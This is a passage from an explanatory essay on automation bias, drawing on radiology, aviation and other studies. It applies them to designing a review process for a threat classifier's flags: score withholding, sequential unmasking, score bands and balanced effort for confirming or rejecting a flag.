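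The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for the moderately experienced, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for the very experienced. The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that judged its radiologists only on those cases would conclude that the least experienced were as good as the most experienced.

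The suggestions had a large influence on the readers, and the beginners' accuracy was 60 points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones. The experiment doesn't show how much of that influence was harmful, because every reading came with a suggestion and the readers' unaided accuracy was not measured. If the beginners would have got 60 percent right on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and the right ones raised it by 20. If they would have got 30 percent right on the harder images, the wrong suggestions lowered it by only ten. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiologists' society that published the study, and Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, both describe gaps like the 60-point one as falls in the radiologists' accuracy, which the experiment cannot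 establish without an unaided baseline.

Sánchez adds that wrong suggestions were far more common than in systems doctors use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The very experienced group also had only five people. Still, the results are worrying for flag review because beginners were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which are the closest thing in this study to false flags. On the study's measure of bias in those cases, beginners averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

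In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with and once without a commercial AI that marks suspected aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery that may burst). On ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless. The three least experienced readers rated 63 percent of these spots as certainly clear without the AI, but 23 percent with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI in 9 of 30 cases without the AI and 21 of 30 with it.

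The three moderately experienced readers moved less, from 60 to 47 percent, which could be chance. The three most experienced rated 63 percent as certainly clear both times. The marks mostly raised suspicion about spots that the same reader had confidently called clear without the AI, so they were not just affecting cases that the readers already found doubtful. But these figures also count readers who moved only from "certainly not" to "likely not", so the marks may have made people less sure without persuading them that there was an aneurysm.

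The same AI also helped the least experienced readers, who found 69 percent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared dropped from 81 to 66 percent with the AI, although with so few readings that drop could be chance. Kim and colleagues probably increased the readers' deference by first showing them five correct marks to build their trust, and then telling them to look at the marks before the scan itself.

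Machines can also mislead people by missing something. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 mammograms with and without a commercial AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they used the AI, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. A reviewer who opens a long chat with one message highlighted could easily look less closely at the messages around it.

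### A wrong number and a wrong treatment

A reviewer usually has to classify a case and recommend what to do about it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents did both for 15 invented patients. They read descriptions of breast images, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" that either agreed with expert opinion or differed from it by at least 33 percentage points. They then chose a BI-RADS category and recommended a biopsy, more imaging, a short-term follow-up or nothing beyond annual screening.

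Every case had one version with a right estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and chance determined which one a resident saw. The gap between the two versions therefore can't be due to the wrong estimates being attached to harder cases, as it could be if the study had compared different images.

The ten early-stage residents recommended the right next step 77.3 percent of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3 percent when it was wrong. Their accuracy on categories fell less, from 57.3 to 38.7 percent. The ten advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed, going from 90.7 to 89.3 percent on next steps and from 88.0 to 85.3 percent on categories.

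Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees may identify a lesion correctly and still let the AI lead them into the wrong treatment. That may well happen, but their averages don't establish it, because the early-stage residents also got more categories wrong. Those residents also had trouble that had little to do with the AI. Even when the AI's estimate was right, they put only 44 percent of the cancers in the right category, though they chose the right next step for 92 percent. When the estimate was wrong, they put 16 percent in the right category and chose the right next step for 48 percent.

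The study gives an organisation a reason to record a reviewer's label and recommended action separately. A reviewer might correctly label a message as vague and still recommend calling the police because the classifier gave it a score of 0.97. If the form only lets the reviewer confirm the flag, nobody will notice the mismatch between the label and the recommendation.

These studies measured different errors, so their figures can't be ranked against each other. The table shows how often people made errors when they worked alone and when the machine's output was wrong.

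| Study and people | Error | Without the machine | With a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues, students | Missed an event | 3% | 41% |
| Screening readers described by Sánchez | Missed a cancer | 29% | 61% |
| Kim and colleagues, least experienced | Did not rate a harmless spot "certainly clear" | 37% | 77% |
| Kim and colleagues, most experienced | Same | 37% | 37% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced | Wrong category | Not measured | 80% |
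| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early-stage | Wrong next step | Not measured | 55% |

In the four groups with a baseline, the wrong output added 32 to 40 points of error in three and none in the fourth, which had three people. Experience seems to help, but with so few people it is hard to say how much, or whether the benefit comes from general skill or from knowing where the machine tends to fail.

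Using a machine can also change how well reviewers work without it. Sánchez describes four Polish endoscopy centres that began using an AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the mix of patients may have changed. But if the doctors did lose some skill, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators, then comparing their work with the AI to their present work without it would understate how much the AI has changed their work.

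### Why people follow

The simplest explanation is that people don't check because checking takes time and the machine is usually right. If that is the full explanation, people who follow a wrong output haven't looked at the evidence against it, and showing them that evidence should stop them from following it.

Skitka tested this with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The students learned how often each source was correct and decided which engine to shut down. Over 18 such choices, they showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly followed the more reliable source when the two differed in reliability. Another 69 students showed no overall preference in a similar problem about an overheating car. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had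 probably not checked the gauges, rather than checked them and believed the computer anyway.

This is decent evidence, but the scenarios made the problem very easy, because people who are told that the computer is right 50 percent of the time and the gauges 80 percent only have to compare two numbers. Two other results fit the effort explanation poorly. In another simulator experiment, telling students they must verify every prompt did not significantly reduce the number of wrong prompts they followed. The early-stage residents had the findings and the AI's estimate in one short text, with nothing to look up, and still followed the estimate.

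Another explanation is excess trust, or believing that the machine is better than it is. If this is right, people should follow the machine more when they rate it more highly, and they may stick with it even after seeing contrary evidence. The residents fit this quite well. On a five-point scale, early-stage residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence of 3, compared with 1 for advanced residents.

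The students in the flight simulator followed most of the monitor's wrong instructions, even though they trusted it less than its accuracy warranted. They guessed that about 82 percent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions did follow fewer of the wrong ones (a correlation of −0.44). So trust may help explain why some people follow more than others, but it can't be the whole reason that so many of the students followed wrong instructions.

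Professional pilots showed a similar gap between what they believed and what they did. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Afterwards, they wrote that such a warning was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire.

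Divided attention is a third possible explanation, and it is central to Parasuraman and Manzey's account. It predicts more errors when other tasks compete with checking, and some errors by people who look straight at the evidence without taking it in. The flight students had to manage a joystick the whole time, but so did the students without the monitor, who missed only 3 percent of the events that the monitor failed to announce to the other group. Workload alone therefore can't explain why the students with the monitor missed 41 percent of those events, but busy people may stop watching whatever a machine seems to be monitoring for them.

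Divided attention is hard to distinguish from avoiding effort, because a person whose gaze drifts will miss the same things as a person who decides not to look. Even the eye-tracking results fit both explanations. One way to separate them is to remove the competing tasks while keeping checking just as laborious. If divided attention causes the errors, most of them should disappear. The brain-scan readers had only one scan and no second task, yet the least experienced still followed the false marks, which is some evidence against divided attention as a general explanation.

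People may also confirm a flag that they don't believe. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. In the flight simulator, students who agreed that the monitor let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). A flag reviewer has both motives, because confirming a flag hands the decision to somebody else and rejecting one could end the reviewer's career if the flagged person later hurts someone. Better evidence or less trust in the classifier would do little to change that reviewer's decision. Their manager would have to change what happens to people who reject a flag in good faith.

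The evidence doesn't support any one of these explanations for every case. In flag review, effort and self-protection seem most likely. Reviewers usually have one case open at a time, but reading an account's full history takes much longer than reading the highlighted line. The consequences for the reviewer also differ greatly between upholding a wrong flag and dismissing a correct one.

### People who were not swayed

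Some of this may have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported no evidence of automation bias in their experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, published in 2022. Their participants, who in one experiment were civil servants, followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's.

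Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use "automation bias" in a different sense. They asked whether people defer more to a machine than to a person. An organisation with a review queue needs to know whether its reviewers make more mistakes with a wrong flag than with no flag, which could happen even if they would defer just as much to a colleague.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of people using AI advice and counted nine that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal will reoffend. The four that found no bias all had experts doing something like their real work. The few studies with such experts that did find bias found much weaker evidence of it. The paper's breakdown of the nine adds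 up to ten, so the exact split is unclear. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the reported bias comes from participants who have no reason to care about the answer.

That criticism is fair for the crowd-worker studies, and it would also apply to students taking part for course credit. But the pilots were professionals in a realistic simulator, and the breast-screening readers were looking at the kind of images they read for a living. It's also not clear that flag reviewers belong with the experts, because someone paid to clear several hundred flags a shift has some of the crowd worker's incentives.

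*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test in a real workplace. Admissions officers at a selective American university reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 based on the predicted chance of admission. The researchers built two models of about equal accuracy and, for each applicant, showed the officers the score from one model, chosen at random. The two models gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants, usually one or two points apart. If the scores swayed the officers, these applicants should have been admitted more often when the officers saw the higher score.

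These applicants were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw, but this may understate the effect. Only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so 0.42 points means roughly a tenth more admissions, and the usual margin of error extends to about a quarter more. The data do rule out a very large effect, such as the one in the mammogram study.

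The officers also had plenty of information besides the score, including recommendation letters that the models had never seen. The score was a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and nobody had to confirm or reject it. Every applicant had a score, so the experiment doesn't show what the officers would have done without one. A reviewer who has a short excerpt and a red label has much less information for judging whether the machine is right.

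Lee and colleagues also describe research by De-Arteaga and colleagues on child-welfare hotline workers, who were less likely to follow a risk score when it was an incorrect estimate, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Organisations hope for this kind of human review, but other overrides are less admirable. After Kentucky introduced recommended bail decisions based on risk scores, judges overrode them in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations. A high override rate shows that people are willing to disagree with the machine, but they may be overriding the wrong recommendations.

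People can also ignore a machine that would have helped them. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, and some of the doctors could use the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with the model and 74 percent for those without it. The model alone scored 92 percent. Nobody knows whether the doctors distrusted its answers, asked it the wrong things or couldn't tell when it was right.

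A reviewer who gives a classifier too little weight can still show automation bias. The chest X-ray readers studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved, yet its uncertain estimates still made their readings worse. A reviewer might reject true flags out of distrust one day and confirm false ones to be safe the next. Telling that reviewer to trust the classifier less would reduce the false confirmations but lead them to reject more true flags.

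### What it does to the queue

The platform's reviewer has so far wrongly confirmed 5 percent of false flags. Suppose the reviewer would also see a threat in 5 percent of those accounts without knowing the classifier had flagged them. The flag then adds no bias. Now suppose the reviewer starts to rely on the classifier and wrongly confirms 30 percent of false flags.

| | No automation bias | 25 points of bias |
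|---|---|---|
| True flags confirmed | 81 | 81 |
| False flags confirmed | 250 | 1,500 |
| Share of confirmed flags that are true | 24.5% | 5.1% |

Another 1,250 harmless people now have a confirmed flag against them. A confirmation now multiplies the odds that a flag is true by 3, down from 18, but the decision authority sees the same word, "confirmed", in either case.

A reviewer who leans on the classifier would presumably confirm more true flags as well. Even if the reviewer confirmed all 90, only 5.7 percent of confirmed flags would be true. The platform would gain nine true cases, but about 139 more people would be wrongly confirmed for each one, and the platform considers a missed attacker only as bad as four wrongful referrals to the police.

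Nobody has measured automation bias in a queue like this one. The 30 percent figure may be too pessimistic, because the machine in the experiments was right often enough for people to trust it somewhat, whereas nearly all of this classifier's flags are false.

But even a small bias would do damage. The reviewer now wrongly confirms about 5 percent of false flags. If that rate rose above about 6.5 percent, a typical confirmed flag would fall below the 20 percent threshold for a police referral. The share of all flags confirmed would rise only from 6.5 to 8 percent, and few supervisors would notice.

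## Deciding what the reviewer sees, and in what order

A review screen can show the classifier's output immediately or withhold it until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. Experiments give moderate support to withholding it as a defence against automation bias, since reviewers can't rely on a score they haven't seen, but they also show that this has drawbacks.

### Judging before seeing the score

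A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. They may have to ask for the answer, wait for it, or commit to one of their own first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such steps reduced people's reliance on wrong AI recommendations more than explaining the recommendations did. People trusted and liked the more effective designs less, and the steps mostly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. So a manager can't judge a review screen by how much reviewers like it, and the extra step may give less help to the reviewers who need it most.

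Other experiments on order have been less encouraging. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, cite one in which predicting first made people only marginally more accurate, and another in which it made no detectable difference. Those experiments used laypeople, so Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists. Each read X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw an AI's answers together with the X-ray, and the other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's. The AI put a red triangle beside any finding for which its confidence was at least 60 percent.

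The triangle's effect is easiest to see near that cut-off, where the triangle appears but the AI's confidence hardly changes. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 20 percent of the findings just below the cut-off and 48 percent of those just above it. Those who judged first reported 25 and 40 percent. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that the triangle itself added 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the answers from the start and 11 for those who judged first, so judging first roughly halved its effect.

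Judging first made little difference to overall accuracy (90 percent, against 91 percent for the others). On the findings with the most reliable answers, the radiologists who judged first did better when the AI was wrong (66 against 62 percent correct) and slightly worse when it was right (94 against 96). With so few radiologists, these differences could be chance. But the AI was right 94 percent of the time, so protection against its errors could help in only a few cases. On the platform that looks for threats, about 98 of every 100 flags are false, so the same protection would matter for nearly every case.

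Judging first didn't take longer. The median time per X-ray was 139 seconds for radiologists who judged first and 152 for the others, although individual averages ranged from about one minute to over six. But forcing steps slowed people down in some of the earlier experiments. If a second step added 30 seconds to each of the platform's 5,090 flags, it would add 42 hours to the 424 that the queue already takes.

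The larger drawback is that people become attached to their first answer. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, and they deferred to the AI in about 5 percent of disagreements. Some of this reluctance was sensible, because only 52 percent of the AI's triangles were correct. But they also seem to have engaged with the AI less. When they reported a finding that the AI hadn't marked, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent in the other group. They called the AI useful on 17 percent of X-rays, compared with 36 percent in the other group. Reopening a finished decision takes effort, so a reviewer who has just typed "not a threat" has a reason to skim whatever comes next.

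A study of pathologists tried to measure how far experts move from their own view. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts did it again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The usual measure of influence is

weight on the AI = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

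An expert who first estimated 20 percent, saw the AI's estimate of 40 percent and settled on 30 percent would have given each estimate a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues fitted all the answers together and found a weight of 0.55 for the experts' own first estimates and 0.44 for the AI's. With a ten-second countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

The AI reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown. But some genetic tests need at least 25 percent tumour cells, and in 67 of 560 readings the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these readings and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

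The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence, because nobody made a second estimate without seeing the AI's. An expert whose first guess was far off would tend to guess nearer the truth on a second try, and therefore nearer a good AI's estimate, even without seeing it. The countdown makes this worse, since hurried guesses vary more. Because everyone worked unaided first, the study also can't show which order is better. A review queue could measure the score's influence much more cleanly by recording one verdict just before the score appears and another just after.

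### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have a stricter version of judging first. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had begun to see features in the crime-scene print that they had really taken from Mayfield's. To prevent this kind of circular reasoning, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed *linear sequential unmasking* in 2015. For a fingerprint it works like this:

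1. The examiner studies only the print from the crime scene.
2. The examiner writes down its features, and how sure they are of them, before seeing anyone else's print.
3. The examiner then receives the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. The examiner may revise the first description, but only within limits, and the file keeps the original along with every change.

In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to decisions that involve no comparison. They proposed ordering information by how objective, relevant and potentially biasing it is. On the platform, that would put the full conversation first, the account's history next and the classifier's output last. The same reasoning applies to a second reader, because a colleague's verdict can influence them too.

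The platform cannot hide the flag itself, because reviewers know that the classifier picked every account in the queue. The platform would have to mix in thousands of ordinary accounts to make an account's presence there uninformative. It takes less work to hide the score, the category and the highlighted line, and to tell reviewers that only about 90 of the 5,090 flags are true.

Reviewers should also have more freedom to revise their first judgment than fingerprint examiners do. In a fingerprint laboratory, the late information is the suspect's print, which shouldn't change what the examiner saw at the crime scene. A reviewer may have good reason to revise, because the classifier may have detected a message that the reviewer overlooked. Strict limits also seem less necessary given that the veterinary radiologists were reluctant to change their answers even without a rule against it.

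### A flag, a score or a band

A flag shown without a score can't be mistaken for a probability, but it doesn't show whether the message barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it. A score shows the difference, but reviewers can misread 0.97 as a 97 percent probability. Another option is to express uncertainty in words. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which hedges such as "I'm not sure but..." reduced overreliance on an AI, though a hedge doesn't show how unsure the reviewer should be.

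A score band can be described with both words and a count. Suppose 490 of the platform's flags score 0.95 or above and the other 4,600 score lower. Suppose also that the reviewer, who hasn't seen the scores, still confirms 90 percent of true flags and 5 percent of false ones in each band.

| | Score 0.95 or above | Score below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 490 | 4,600 |
| True flags | 40 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are true | 8.2% | 1.1% |
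| True flags confirmed | 36 | 45 |
| False flags confirmed | about 22 | about 228 |
| Share of confirmed flags that are true | 61.5% | 16.5% |

Labeling the upper band "high risk" would encourage reviewers to confirm its flags, although 450 of the 490 are false. The label "About 1 in 12 flags at this level is true" is harder to misread.

The band may be more useful to the decision authority than to the reviewer. Overall, 24.5 percent of confirmed flags are true, just above the platform's 20 percent threshold for a police referral, but in this example one group is far above the threshold and another is below it. A program can attach the band to the file after the reviewer has finished, so that it informs the decision without influencing the review. The real gap between the groups would probably be narrower than in the table, because the classifier and the reviewer read the same words, and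 the reviewer is therefore likely to confirm false flags more often when their scores are high.

### The evidence and the explanation

Reviewers need the underlying evidence more than any of these summaries. Warren and colleagues recruited 208 people online to check factual claims with an AI's help. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open the two documents it had used. One group got no further explanation, one got a written argument for the verdict, and one got a written explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

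People said they had used the documents in 68 percent of decisions, more than anything else on the screen. They accepted 73 percent of the AI's correct verdicts and 36 percent of its wrong ones, and the explanations made no significant difference to how often they accepted its verdicts. But fewer people opened all the documents when they had an explanation (55 to 57 percent) than when they didn't (83 percent). Reading less may have been efficient in this task, since the explanations summarised the documents. But a reviewer who reads only a summary of a conversation will miss whatever the classifier missed.

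The documents were one click away in the same window, which probably matters a great deal. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies where links led to outside sources, people followed only 10 to 28 percent of the links.

The wording of the question may matter too. In pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people use an AI, so they asked instead whether to use its prediction. A platform that wants independent readings should ask reviewers "Is this person threatening someone?" instead of "Is this flag correct?" This recommendation rests on three pilot sessions, but the change is easy to make.

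Evidence helps less if people look for it with an answer already in mind. In one of the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people saw a language model's answer and then researched the question online. They became more confident in that answer even when it was wrong.

Highlighting has a similar problem. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) compares experts who labelled medical terms in text from scratch with experts who had suggestions already filled in. The first group found a median of 64 percent of the harder compound terms, and the second found 31 percent. Every expert without suggestions tagged a particular mention of a clot in the heart, compared with 46 percent of those with suggestions. A highlighted line can save a reviewer time, but it should appear after the first reading.

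Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to work out the missing picture in visual puzzles. People answered first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and finally after seeing its explanation.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
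|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy and left confidence almost unchanged. When the explanation was shown, confidence rose slightly, but accuracy barely changed. A supervisor who uses a reviewer's stated confidence to decide which flags need another look would therefore be relying on the wrong measure.

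The same researchers then gave 80 people verbal reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on six of every ten. This time written explanations helped a lot. People who saw the AI's explanation answered 72.5 percent correctly, compared with 48.5 percent for those who saw only its answer and 47 percent for those who saw its probabilities. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation still found the right answer 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for those who saw only its answer.

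One likely reason is that readers had everything they needed on the page to check the argument against the question. Explanations may not help as much with a flagged message, even though it is also text, because the reviewer may need facts that aren't in it. Whether "see you all on Friday" is a threat, for example, depends on what happens on Friday, which a reviewer can't learn by reading the message more carefully. An explanation is useful if it points to particular lines the reviewer can check, but a statement that the message "shows signs of violent intent" only repeats the flag.

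Seeing that several parts of a system agree can make people trust it more, even when agreement doesn't make it more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that assessed both photographs and specifications. People followed its advice more often when they could see that the two assessments agreed, although the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether they agreed or not. Before displaying "flagged by both the text and image models", a platform should check whether such flags are more often correct.

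Another option is to show the reviewer an argument for each side. Recchia and colleagues did this with difficult questions on which the model was right about 75 percent of the time. Seeing arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. This approach is more useful in a queue where the classifier is nearly always wrong, although a fluent argument for innocence could also lead a reviewer to dismiss one of the 90 true flags.

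### The effort of disagreeing

Many review forms let a person accept the machine's output with one click but require an explanation or a correction to reject it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure presented as an AI's reading of the table. They marked each figure correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to type in the right figure whenever they chose "incorrect".

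The people who had to type corrected fewer figures than those who only had to click, and they let more wrong ones stand. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy did not suffer, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent for those who clicked. That difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the people were and how long they took. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference.

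The extra typing in effect raised the threshold for saying "incorrect". Whether that does harm depends on which mistakes are common and how bad they are, and a form designer who adds a text box is unlikely to have considered either. On the platform, if reviewers must write a paragraph to reject a flag but only click to confirm it, they will wrongly confirm flags on more harmless people. Even a small rise in wrong confirmations would put a typical confirmed flag below the threshold for a police referral. The platform will instead miss more true cases if confirming a flag opens a long referral form and rejecting it takes a click.

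Confirming and rejecting a flag should therefore take the same effort. Beck and colleagues suggest giving the judgement and the correction to different people, and a platform could have someone other than the reviewer write the referral. Removing all the writing would also make the two verdicts equally easy, but the decision authority would then receive only the word "confirmed".

Sequential unmasking makes reviewers justify any change to their first verdict. People already dislike changing their minds, and they will do it even less if they have to write a sentence to change a verdict but only click to keep it. The simplest fix is to ask for a one-sentence justification whether or not the verdict changes.

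### One message, two screens

Suppose someone writes in a school group chat, "None of you will be laughing after Friday," and the classifier scores the message 0.97. The following design combines these findings, though most of them come from tasks quite unlike judging threats.

The first screen shows the whole conversation in order, with the time of each message but no score, category or highlighting. A line at the top reads "About 2 in 100 flagged accounts are true cases." The reviewer answers "yes", "no" or "can't tell" to whether the writer is threatening to hurt someone. Whatever the answer, they copy the line that mattered most, give a percentage and recommend an action.

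The reviewer notices that the group has been arguing about a football match on Friday. They choose "no", copy a line about the match, write 2 percent and recommend no action. The program saves this verdict, and nobody can edit it afterwards.

For most rejected flags the review ends there. In the banded example, the reviewer rejects about 4,330 flags with scores below 0.95, and five of these are true. That is about 0.1 percent, well under the 0.5 percent that makes a review worthwhile. Of the roughly 430 rejected flags in the upper band, four are true, or 0.9 percent, so these deserve another look. The second screen therefore opens after a rejection only if the score is 0.95 or above. It also opens after every confirmation, so the reviewer sees it for about 760 of the 5,090 flags.

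This message qualifies. The second screen shows that about 1 in 12 flags at this level is true, and it highlights two lines. One is the message about laughing. The other, which the reviewer had overlooked, comes forty messages later, where the same person asks when the caretaker locks the side door.

The reviewer can now keep the first verdict or change it. Either way, they must write one sentence explaining the choice by pointing to something in the conversation, not just to the high score. They change "no" to "can't tell" and 2 percent to 15, and write, "Asks when the side door is locked, which the match doesn't explain." They now recommend finding out more before anyone acts. Both verdicts stay in the file with the score band, so the next person can see what the reviewer thought before seeing the classifier's output and which line changed their mind.

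## Choosing reviewers and giving them the context they lack

A reviewer judging "None of you will be laughing after Friday" draws on three kinds of knowledge. *Subject skill* means knowing how teenagers joke and how people who plan violence tend to write. *Technical context* might mean knowing that this classifier gives high scores to boasting before sports matches. *Case context* means knowing about the match on Friday and the later question about the side door.

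A psychologist who has studied threats for twenty years may not know what the classifier tends to get wrong, and an engineer who built the classifier may be a poor judge of threats. Neither can know about the match unless it comes up in the conversation or somebody tells them.

### Skill in the subject

When someone applies for an Australian passport, face recognition software searches existing passport photographs for the same face under another name. A member of staff then checks the closest matches, which is much like reviewing flags. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on this task. Each person saw an applicant's photograph above eight candidates and had 18 seconds to pick the matching face or answer that it wasn't there. Half the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant, and the rest contained only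 lookalikes.

The 24 passport staff who did these checks as part of their daily work got 48.1 percent right, and 48 students and members of the public got 47.6 percent. Seven specialist examiners, who investigate suspected fraud and spend much of their day comparing faces, got 69.1 percent. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent, slightly better than the ordinary staff, but would never have caught a fraud.

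The examiners did better because they picked the wrong face less often. When the applicant's photograph was in the list, they answered "not there" about as often as everyone else. If skill works the same way with threats, expert reviewers would wrongly confirm fewer flags than other reviewers but reject about as many true ones.

The ordinary staff had worked at the passport office for 8.2 years on average, and those who had been there longer did no better. Individual scores among the passport officers ranged from 20 to 85 percent. In an earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photographs with the person standing in front of them. They accepted 14 percent of the fraudulent photographs, and again some officers were far better than others for reasons unrelated to experience or training.

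Nobody knows what made the examiners better. They may have had a natural talent for faces, or they may have learned from feedback and from working beside other specialists. With only seven examiners, their average could also be off by ten points or more. The 2015 study recommends choosing staff by testing them on a simulation of the job, which seems right whatever the cause. A platform that hires reviewers for their years in content moderation may gain little accuracy by doing so.

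Skilled reviewers are also somewhat less likely to be misled by bad advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in emergency and internal medicine, who read such images less often. Every X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. In those two cases, 28 percent of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times, compared with 42 percent of the other doctors. Only 28 percent of the radiologists and 17 percent of the others got both cases right.

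More than 70 percent of the radiologists got at least one of the two cases wrong. Some would have done so without any advice, but nobody read the X-rays unaided, so we can't tell how many. Still, the radiologists were much more accurate with right suggestions than with wrong ones, and the difference was about as large as it was for the other doctors. This is less encouraging than the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which the most experienced readers were much more accurate than beginners when the suggestion was wrong.

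The radiologists also thought less of a suggestion when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague, but the suggestion influenced their diagnoses just as much. So a manager who asks reviewers whether they trust the classifier will learn little about how much they follow it.

### Knowing how the classifier errs

A little general knowledge of AI may make a reviewer worse at deciding when to doubt a flag, although technical context ought to help. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an answer that was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their own. They also scored each person's background in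 AI from quiz questions, experience with software and how much the person had heard about AI.

People with the least background switched after the AI's advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. The rise was steepest for familiarity, which meant having heard about AI from friends or the news. The rate for that measure rose from 19 to 29 percent, then fell to 22.

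This is fairly weak evidence that a little knowledge can mislead. The rates count every switch, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement. Horowitz and Kahn do report that among people with the least confidence in their own ability, accuracy rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as background increased. But very few people were at the top of the scale, with only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answering both quiz questions correctly. People who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with AI.

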